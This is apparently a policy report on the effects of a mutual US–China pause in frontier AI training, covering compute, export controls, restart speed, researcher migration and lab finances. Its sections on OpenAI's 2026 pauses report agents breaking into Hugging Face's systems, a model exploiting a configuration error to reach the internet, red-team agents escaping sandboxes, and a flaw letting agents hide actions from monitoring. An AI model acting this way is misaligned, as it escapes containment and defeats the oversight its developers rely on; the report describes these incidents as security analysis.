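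In the United States, a lack of power or permission to build is more likely to hold back new chips. Local opposition has already delayed or blocked many data centres, and a pause could strengthen it. Residents might ask why they should accept a new data centre's noise and demand for electricity when companies were not allowed to train better models in it. But a pause of two or three years would also give utilities time to finish power plants and reduce the power shortage.

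Chinese residents have fewer ways to stop a project that officials support, so local opposition is probably a smaller obstacle there. But the AI Futures Project expected China's energy advantage to matter mainly in the 2030s, after its chip industry had had longer to develop. Electricity is therefore a reason for the United States to worry about a pause of many years rather than one of a year or two. Power can also limit Chinese companies. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

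### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

Export controls would probably affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute more than the pause would. If the controls stayed in place, China's stock of chips would grow mainly through domestic production and smuggling. If Washington relaxed them because Chinese labs had stopped frontier training, the chips China bought would still be there when the pause ended. American chipmakers might push for looser controls, particularly if orders at home fell.

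A training ban could reduce smuggling by making the need for banned chips less urgent, but a company that expected training to resume would still want them. Smuggling also makes it harder to know how much compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The difference between those figures is almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

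Chinese companies have found it easier to rent advanced chips than to buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary abroad. But Chinese companies could generally still rent them.

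The November rule targets that gap. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC "the remote access has been curtailed", but it is too early to know how well the rule works.

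If Chinese companies lost access to all the chips they use remotely, their compute would fall by more than a third. By the formula used above, that would add about two months to the American lead, provided the labs' compute fell by the same share. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data between countries. One of its readers considers Chinese limits on exporting user data a bigger obstacle. Neither obstacle seems to prevent such runs, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia.

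Rented chips are also a poor way to prepare for the end of a pause. A Chinese company would have to keep paying for them while it couldn't use them for frontier training, and Washington could cut off its access just before training resumed. Chips inside China would be much harder to take away, so a country that expected a pause would have good reason to buy chips or make its own.

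## How fast frontier training could restart

The chips a country adds during a pause give it an advantage in frontier training only after the pause ends. They could create a hardware overhang, which is compute that accumulates while training is limited and allows unusually fast progress afterwards. Most people who worry about overhangs are concerned about safety, since researchers would have less time to study each new model. But an overhang could also affect the balance between the two countries, because a lead that would have taken six months to close before the pause might take only a few weeks to close after it.

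### Two models of what follows a halt

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, compares two simplified models of progress after a halt. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year halt delays all later progress by two years. In the other, labs quickly catch up to where they would have been without the halt.

Suppose the United States scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, China scores 153, and both have been gaining 14 points a year when a two-year pause begins. If progress resumes at the old rate, the United States goes from 160 when the pause ends to 174 a year later. If labs instead make up the two years of missed progress soon after the restart, the United States jumps to about 188 and China to about 181. The United States leads by 7 points in both cases.

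The choice of model matters more if the two countries had been progressing at different rates before the pause. If the United States had been gaining 20 points a year, a quick catch-up would soon widen its lead to 19 points, whereas at the old rates that would take another two years. If China had been closing the gap, a quick catch-up would soon narrow it by as much as China would have without the pause.

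AI Impacts thinks the truth lies between the two models but doesn't know where. In one of its thought experiments, someone trains a model the size of GPT-4 in 2018. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, labs could probably make up for lost time just by using more compute. If it would have been much worse, they would also need better methods and more experience.

A full catch-up seems unlikely because labs learn from each increase in scale. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and a pause would interrupt these benefits. The speed of the restart would also depend on how the pause ended. Labs could use all their extra compute at once if the agreement suddenly expired or collapsed, but not if the agreement released it in stages.

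### The search for earlier overhangs

The same group looked for overhangs in other technologies, cases in which something external interrupted steady progress and a burst of faster progress followed. It examined several hundred graphs of cost, output and performance and found only one case that came close, the land speed record.

The land speed record stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and private buyers could easily get jet engines after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and it rose very quickly for two years, but it never quite returned to its earlier trend and then stalled again.

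Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also sped up after slow periods, but technical problems within each field caused the slowdowns, so these cases are weak evidence about bans. Prohibition in the United States is closer to a ban that ended completely. Nobody has found good data on the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

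The lack of examples may be because governments rarely remove restrictions completely, investors and researchers move to other fields, and suppliers have less reason to improve their products when a major customer stops buying. Judging by the search, AI development would most likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

The main reply is that AI differs from most technologies because compute keeps improving independently of frontier training. Labs can also turn extra chips into better models more directly than most industries can turn better inputs into better products. But compute is only partly independent, because a training halt would affect some of the biggest buyers of AI chips. Builders of record-breaking cars, by contrast, bought a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so engine makers didn't need them.

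The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a looser comparison. They largely stopped the construction of new battleships, but aircraft continued to improve, and the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly during the Second World War. The war explains this surge better than the overhang that some people see in it, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. Even so, an agreement can limit one weapon while progress elsewhere makes a different one more useful.

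### Why the same progress would take fewer months

Gan's model gives a result between AI Impacts' two extremes. In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months, so the speed of research doubles with each year of the halt.

In Gan's model, progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field would take 18 months without a halt. Research speeds up along the way, so the same progress would take about 32 months at the starting speed. At twice the starting speed, it would take about 16 months, and continued growth in compute would shorten that to 11.2 months.

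To get the general formula, let *s* be the number of months the stretch takes without a halt, and *h* the length of the halt in months. With research speed doubling every 12 months, the amount of work in the stretch is proportional to 2^(*s*/12) − 1. After the halt, everything happens 2^(*h*/12) times as fast, so the new time *t* satisfies:

2^(*h*/12) × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 2^(*s*/12) − 1

Solving for *t* gives:

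*t* = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(*s*/12) − 1) / 2^(*h*/12)]

In Gan's model, better AI also speeds up research, but that effect cancels out because labs pass through the same capability levels with or without the halt.

| Length of halt | Research speed at restart | Months to cover the stretch | Total, including the halt | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| One year | 2 times | 11.2 | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
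| Two years | 4 times | 6.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| Three years | 8 times | 3.6 | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

A one-year halt delays the final milestone by only about five months, because faster research makes up the rest. Labs recover 57 percent of the lost time after a one-year halt, but only 40 percent after a three-year halt. They also pass through the final stretch much faster, which leaves less time for safety tests or for a rival to respond.

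### How a six-month lead could become five weeks

The same acceleration lets a follower cover the leader's recent progress in less time than the leader took. Suppose two countries have equal compute, one is six months behind, and neither learns from the other. The leader's last six months of progress would take about 5.1 months at the speed both countries have reached when the pause begins. With compute still growing, the follower could do that work in 4.4 months.

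After a one-year pause, the follower would need only 2.4 months to reach the leader's pre-pause level, and after a two-year pause, 1.2 months. The capability gap would be the same as when the pause began. But if both countries restarted on the same day after two years, the follower's lag when it reached that level would be 1.2 months instead of six.

A lead of a few weeks could still matter, since each week would bring more progress than before. But governments need time to turn a better model into better weapons or cyber defences, and a five-week lead may be too short to give them much advantage.

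If the follower had a sixteenth of the leader's compute, as the Institute for Progress estimates for Chinese labs, it would do research a quarter as fast in Gan's model. By the same formula, it would need about 13.4 months to reach the leader's level at the start of a pause, 8.0 months after one year and 4.4 months after two. The leader would move ahead much faster once it restarted, so the gap would widen again, though copying would help the follower close part of it.

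All these figures assume that compute grows as fast during the halt as before it. If companies bought fewer chips and compute doubled only once a year, a two-year halt would have the same effect as a one-year halt in the table. If compute stopped growing during the halt and then returned to its old growth rate, the stretch would still take 18 months. The figures also leave out new methods that people might discover during the halt, which would make the restart faster.

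Gan's biggest omission is probably the difficulty of restarting. Gan assumes that labs could use all their new chips effectively from the first day, even though nobody would have done a frontier training run for years.

### What labs would need on the first day

A frontier run requires many chips working together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of them in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that kept such a cluster idle could restart quickly, but it would earn nothing from the chips during the pause.

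Most companies would probably use the chips to serve customers. If a lab divided its compute as Gan assumes, moving all of its capability research compute to customers would slightly more than double the compute available to them. Returning to the old split would then take away more than half of the compute customers were using. Companies would have to break or renegotiate contracts, or wait for new chips.

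Labs save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after an interruption. These copies would be very useful after a pause of a few weeks. After two years, a lab might prefer to start over with better methods and any new data it had been allowed to collect, unless an emergency made speed more important.

New chips could also cause delays, because engineers would have to adapt their software to them and learn to handle breakdowns in a larger cluster. Small runs would help, but some problems appear only at full scale. Labs would also need enough people who remembered how to manage a frontier run, and a tested procedure for deciding that it was safe to begin.

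A pause can't last as long if the leader is slow to restart training, because the follower has more time to get ahead before the leader responds. The limit of 18.9 months in Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, cooperation can hold only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, until month 10.9.

However, a country that keeps a cluster ready to resume frontier training within days of a violation could also use it to break the pause just as quickly. The other country might therefore suspect it of planning to cheat, even if the preparations are meant as a deterrent.

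### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly a lab can restart. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

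OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety.

OpenAI's August pause was much narrower than a national training halt. OpenAI continued smaller runs, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September.

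The chips were available throughout. Most of the delay came from security work, such as isolating risky programs from the internet and improving the systems that monitor models. OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures for either. It estimated that monitored model use needed about 20 percent more compute because of the new monitoring. A lab could therefore restart with the same chips and still have less compute for research.

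The pause was also one-sided. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to resume quickly that it would not have had if all its competitors had stopped too.

### The eleven-day pause in September

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered training of its most capable models. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws.

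OpenAI fixed the security flaws that had prompted its pause and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A lab with its staff, chips and software in place can therefore restart in less than two weeks, even if it has to make major security repairs first. But after a two-year halt by countries with equal compute, an 11-day delay would use up about 30 percent of the leader's 1.2-month lead.

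The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restarted training more than three weeks before it disclosed this on 23 October. During a mutual pause, a delay that long could leave a rival much less time to respond. Governments couldn't rely on companies to announce a restart, so they would need inspectors or intelligence agencies to detect one.

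A quick restart can also leave problems unfixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

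Neither pause shows whether a hardware overhang would produce a burst of progress, because at Gan's assumed rate of growth, compute increases by only about 5 percent in two weeks. The pauses also ended before many employees would have left or the company would have had to take chips back from customers. Both pauses are therefore better evidence about restarting after a short interruption than after a years-long treaty.

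### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 shows how a country can prepare to restart while still complying. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, with no inspections to enforce the halt. The American government announced at the end of 1959 that it no longer considered itself bound, but it didn't resume testing.

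The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. It carried out dozens of tests over about two months, including one on 30 October of a bomb of roughly 50 megatons, the most powerful ever exploded. A series of that size would have needed weapons, test sites and measuring equipment prepared well in advance.

The United States held an underground nuclear test on 15 September 1961 but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Technical readiness explains only part of the delay, because President John F. Kennedy also had political reasons to hesitate. Still, the Soviet Union had completed a large series of tests before the United States began a comparable one.

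AI companies could legally make similar preparations during a pause by gathering data, writing software and connecting new chips. Unlike the nuclear laboratories, which had new designs ready to test, an AI company would have to complete a training run before it had a new model. A country that prepared for a sudden restart would therefore still need weeks or months to gain anything from it, which would give its rival some time to respond.

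### Which country could prepare better

American labs have already trained models on very large clusters. During a pause, they could use permitted training runs to keep their engineers in practice and test new hardware. Chinese labs could do the same on a smaller scale, since they would have fewer chips to spare, but they would have less experience to draw on when full-sized runs resumed. The American advantage in experience would fade in a long pause, as engineers left and new chips replaced the ones the labs knew how to use.

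China's government might find it easier than the US government to coordinate a restart. It could tell companies to keep clusters ready, or to move chips from serving customers back to training on a set date. An American company would have to weigh keeping a cluster idle against the revenue it could earn, and its customers would probably complain if it suddenly took back half their capacity. Washington could pay companies to keep chips in reserve, but it would have to arrange this before the pause ended.

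Safety requirements could also affect who restarts first. If American labs had to repeat the kind of security checks that OpenAI made in 2026 and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs could begin weeks earlier. American labs could reduce this delay by completing checks during the pause, though some checks can be done only once a model is training.

Their lead in chips would let American labs restart somewhat late and still stay ahead. With a sixteenth of American labs' compute and no copying, Chinese labs would need about 4.4 months after a two-year pause to reach the level American labs had before it, so American labs could restart up to four months late without losing their lead. If China had matched American compute by the end of the pause, a delay of just over five weeks would be enough to lose it.

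## Where researchers would go during a halt

To restart quickly, a country needs people who know how to manage a frontier training run, and a halt would give many of them a reason to leave. American researchers can change jobs and countries much more easily than Chinese ones, and many researchers in American labs come from China. Researchers moving during a halt could therefore favour one country, even if both stopped training on the same day.

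### Skill that nobody has written down

Papers describe a model's design and results but leave out much of what a lab learns from training. Large runs break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Its software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work by engineers. That software stays with the company when an engineer leaves, but the people who wrote it know best how to adapt it to new chips or a bigger cluster.

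Unwritten skill can disappear if nobody uses it. From 1975 to 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material code-named Fogbank for an American nuclear warhead. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the method took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised.

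A two-year training halt would probably do less damage, because most of the same people would still be working somewhere, and a threshold pause would let them practise on smaller runs. The greater risk is that they would move to a rival. An engineer who does so takes their knowledge along, but their former colleagues still have most of it. A move from an American lab to a Chinese one could therefore help China more than it hurts the United States.

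### Where leading researchers work

Much of the data on AI talent comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the education and jobs of samples of its authors from 2019 and 2022. The Economist did the same for almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 papers from 2025. The table combines The Economist's results with earlier figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

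| NeurIPS authors sampled | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Work for American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions, share with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

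These figures may exaggerate China's strength in frontier training. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and Chinese companies publish more openly, while many of the best American researchers work in labs that keep their methods secret. NeurIPS also covers far more than large language models.

There is little evidence on how much American frontier labs depend on Chinese-born researchers. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence" lab in 2025 described half of them as from China. The labs' dependence therefore seems to vary a great deal.

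### How many return to China

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, followed the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the true share moving to China could be from about 6 to 17 percent. The study also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so someone at an American company's lab in Beijing would count as having stayed.

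A few returnees can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, KrASIA reports.

The Economist found a stronger movement back to China than Carnegie did. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. The two results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had positions in the United States in 2019, whereas The Economist's sample includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries. The Economist's sample also omits people who joined secretive American labs and stopped publishing.

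Fewer people are arriving to replace those who leave. According to JBizNews, Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, although arrivals still outnumbered departures. Chinese enrolment at American universities has fallen from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, based on figures in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026).

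China also needs returnees less than it once did. The Hoover Institution (2026) found career histories for 271 of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers, and 145 of those 271 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The share was lower among the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, ten of whom had been only at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a foreign degree, but researchers can spend time at a foreign institution without earning a degree there.

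The Hoover study also found that 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. The study included only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so someone who left Beijing for California and stayed at Google would not appear in it. The figure is therefore not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general.

### What a halt would change for staff

A research pause would displace far more people than a threshold pause, because labs under a threshold pause could still assign most researchers to smaller experiments. Under either, the people who run the largest training jobs would lose the work that many of them joined the labs to do.

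American labs give employees much of their pay in shares earned over several years. If a halt reduced the value of those shares, employees would have less to lose by leaving. California, where most of these labs are based, also does not enforce most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. Chinese law lets employers impose such restrictions for up to two years if they pay compensation.

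Chinese researchers face tighter limits on travel. Since early 2026, some AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, so the rule could cover a junior engineer with a rare skill. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September, Beijing had extended the requirement to spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the rules cover.

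Published rules that took effect in China on 15 September let the authorities bar people who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

China's travel curbs would help it keep its AI researchers during a halt, but they could also discourage those abroad from returning. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that moves back to China may now be "one way journeys". A researcher in California might spend a two-year pause near family in Beijing, but not if they could be stuck there when American labs started hiring again.

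A mutual pause would also remove one reason for Chinese researchers to return home. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei that people could now work at the frontier in China too. Neither country could offer that if training had stopped in both, so pay, family, visas and politics would count for more in the decision.

Suppose American and Chinese labs each employ 1,000 frontier researchers, and 30 percent of the researchers at American labs who were educated in China leave for Chinese labs. That is three times the share that moved over six years in the Carnegie sample. If 15 percent of the researchers at American labs were educated in China, 45 people move, and China ends up with 1,045 researchers to America's 955, a lead of 9 percent. If half were educated in China, 150 people move and China's lead is 35 percent.

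### American visas and the June order

If labs dismissed training staff during a halt, American immigration rules could lead foreign researchers to leave the United States. A worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Simon reports that people born in China made up 12 percent of workers approved for H-1B visas in 2023. Chinese nationals made up almost a quarter of participants in a program that lets science and engineering graduates work temporarily after their studies. Many established researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, so the risk is greatest for those early in their careers.

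Simon argues that broad restrictions hurt the United States more than China, because American research depends on foreign talent. Retention data supports his argument. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering from 2017 to 2019, 83 percent were still in the United States in 2023. But that was before the Trump administration began revoking the visas of some Chinese students with government ties.

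Washington has also shown that it can cut off foreign researchers without deporting anyone. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company turned the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department.

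The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cyber abilities. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order relied on the principle that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it.

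The order covered British and Indian employees as much as Chinese ones. If Washington imposed similar limits throughout a pause, foreign staff could not do safety research on the best American models. Labs would then have little work for some of their most experienced people, who might move abroad to work.

### Five places to go

The balance would change least if researchers moved into safety research. They could stay with the same employer, use many of the same skills and return to training frontier models later. Labs in both countries could keep their teams together this way, but only if someone paid for work that brings in little revenue.

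Applied work would also keep researchers in their own country. Some would help hospitals, banks or factories use existing models, and others would move into robotics. Chan notes that robots and other AI with a physical body are a key target of China's new $138 billion state venture fund, so Beijing could steer researchers towards a field it already wants to expand. American companies could offer high salaries for similar work. Both countries would gain from wider use of AI, but their researchers would slowly lose their frontier training skills.

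Work on chips could help China more than the United States. AI researchers can write software that gets more out of Huawei's chips, though they can't solve the shortage of advanced chipmaking machines. Chan says export controls have already pushed Chinese labs to work more closely with domestic chipmakers. American researchers could do the same for Nvidia's or Google's chips, but the software for those is already mature, so each extra engineer would probably make less difference. China would get most of this benefit after the pause, when its labs could use the chips for frontier training.

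If a pause bound only the United States and China, a third country with money and chips could weaken both by hiring their researchers and continuing frontier training itself. The United States would probably lose more researchers than China, since they can leave freely, but it could use export controls to limit the host country's supply of chips.

China has already tried to stop one such departure. Manus, an AI company that started in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during its investigation.

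Researchers would shift the balance most directly by moving to the rival country's labs. The travel curbs would make it difficult to move from China to the United States, so most of those who switched countries would probably go from the United States to China. During a mutual pause, a Chinese lab could not legally use a new arrival's knowledge for a frontier training run, but it could start learning from that person immediately. Inspectors who count chips would not detect this.

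### How the West kept Soviet weapons scientists at home

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, scientists who had worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons earned little or went unpaid for months. Western governments feared that countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked. By about 2010 it had spent more than $800 million on projects involving tens of thousands of scientists.

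Washington recruited some scientists as well. A 1992 law let up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet states immigrate without a job offer.

The political scientist Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists to see whether the payments helped. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured intentions, and the scientists who won grants may already have been less willing to go.

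Stronger evidence comes from a separate programme for Soviet scientists in general. The financier George Soros funded more than 28,000 small grants, which required a minimum number of publications. The economist Ina Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below that minimum. She found that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science.

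American auditors were much less impressed by a related programme at the US Department of Energy. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. The programme was meant to reduce the danger from existing weapons experts, but officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

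The Moscow centre also depended on good relations. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw and left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

### What carries over to AI labs

Small payments worked partly because Soviet scientists had few alternatives. Leading AI researchers have many, and Walsh mentions American pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Paying 10,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $10 billion a year, more than ten times what the Moscow centre spent in about 16 years, and many would still earn less than before. A retention programme might therefore work better if it offered interesting problems, access to large models and secure visas as well as money.

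The auditors' findings suggest that governments would need to decide carefully whom to pay. A company offered a subsidy for each frontier researcher would have an incentive to classify ordinary programmers as frontier researchers. Governments could start with people who had recently managed large training runs, but they would need the labs' help to identify them.

If a lab kept its team together, the team could restart quickly if the other side broke the agreement, but it could also carry out a secret training run. Keeping a weapons institute open has the same drawback. Breaking up the teams would make cheating harder, but it would leave both countries slower to respond to a violation and put more experienced people on the job market, where the other country or a third one could hire them.

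The Soviet programmes also gave Western funders regular contact with the institutes, so the funders had some idea of who still worked there. The United States and China are unlikely to pay each other's researchers. If each paid only its own, neither would get that information about the other or know from it whether an engineer who disappeared from public work was designing chips, teaching or preparing a secret training run.

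## Which AI sector could afford to wait

Keeping research teams and data centres ready through a two-year halt would be expensive, and AI companies differ widely in how long they could pay for it. They would spend less on training and still earn money from existing models, but their valuations might fall because investors have paid for future models that would arrive late or never.

American labs get most of their money from customers and investors. The biggest Chinese developers can draw on profits from shopping, games or advertising, and some smaller Chinese labs have state backing. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts America's use of "abundant private capital" to build the best models with China's emphasis on deployment. A pause would therefore threaten what American investors are paying for more directly than it would threaten Chinese deployment.

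### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before listing on the stock market. Its annualised revenue figure comes from its filings, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed sources. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relies on press reports of an investor presentation, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) relays reports from The Information and the Financial Times.

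| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | About $13.5 billion, including share-based pay |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Latest valuation | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

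Dina reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples to about $105 billion. But OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Unnamed sources attributed the lack of growth to GPT-6.2's cool reception.

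Anthropic has far more cash to fall back on than OpenAI. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November it raised $107 billion, of which about $2 billion went to its founders. Together, that makes more than $230 billion, not counting what it has earned or spent since June. OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round in December.

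### Why a halt might save little on chips

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Without that $5.93 billion, the company's $693 million operating loss for the half-year would have been a profit of about $5.2 billion.

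Anthropic rents most of its chips on long contracts, and it would owe much of the rent even if it stopped training. It has to pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses their capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts and finds that Anthropic can't cancel contracts worth 70 percent of that total. Other totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that the highest figure combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

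The biggest exception is a contract with SpaceXAI, which will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Cancelling would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year and cost SpaceXAI the same amount in revenue. The American AI sector as a whole would save nothing unless SpaceXAI found another customer or cut its own costs.

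A government ban on training might help labs renegotiate their contracts with suppliers, but the suppliers could reply that the chips still work for serving customers. Anthropic says it has more demand than it can serve, so it could probably sell some of the freed capacity. However, its customers are free to leave, and its suppliers would still expect payment.

### A two-year runway

A company's runway is how long its cash will last. Suppose a lab has $30 billion in cash and $50 billion in annual revenue. Each year it spends $20 billion on serving customers, including staff and sales, and $50 billion on training, half of it under contracts it can't cancel. These figures are invented.

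| Invented case (billions of dollars a year) | Revenue | Service cost | Fixed commitments | Other training spending | Annual balance | How long $30 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 50 | 20 | 25 | 25 | −20 | 18 months |
| Halt | 50 | 20 | 25 | 0 | +5 | Indefinitely |
| Halt, and revenue falls 30% | 35 | 14 | 25 | 0 | −4 | 7.5 years |
| Halt, but all training costs are fixed | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 | −20 | 18 months |
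| Halt, all training costs fixed, revenue falls 30% | 35 | 14 | 50 | 0 | −29 | About 12 months |

If the lab can cancel half its training costs, it survives a two-year halt even after losing 30 percent of its revenue, but the halt saves it no money if it can't cancel any of them. The example leaves out revenue growth and new investment, both of which would be easier to get if training continued.

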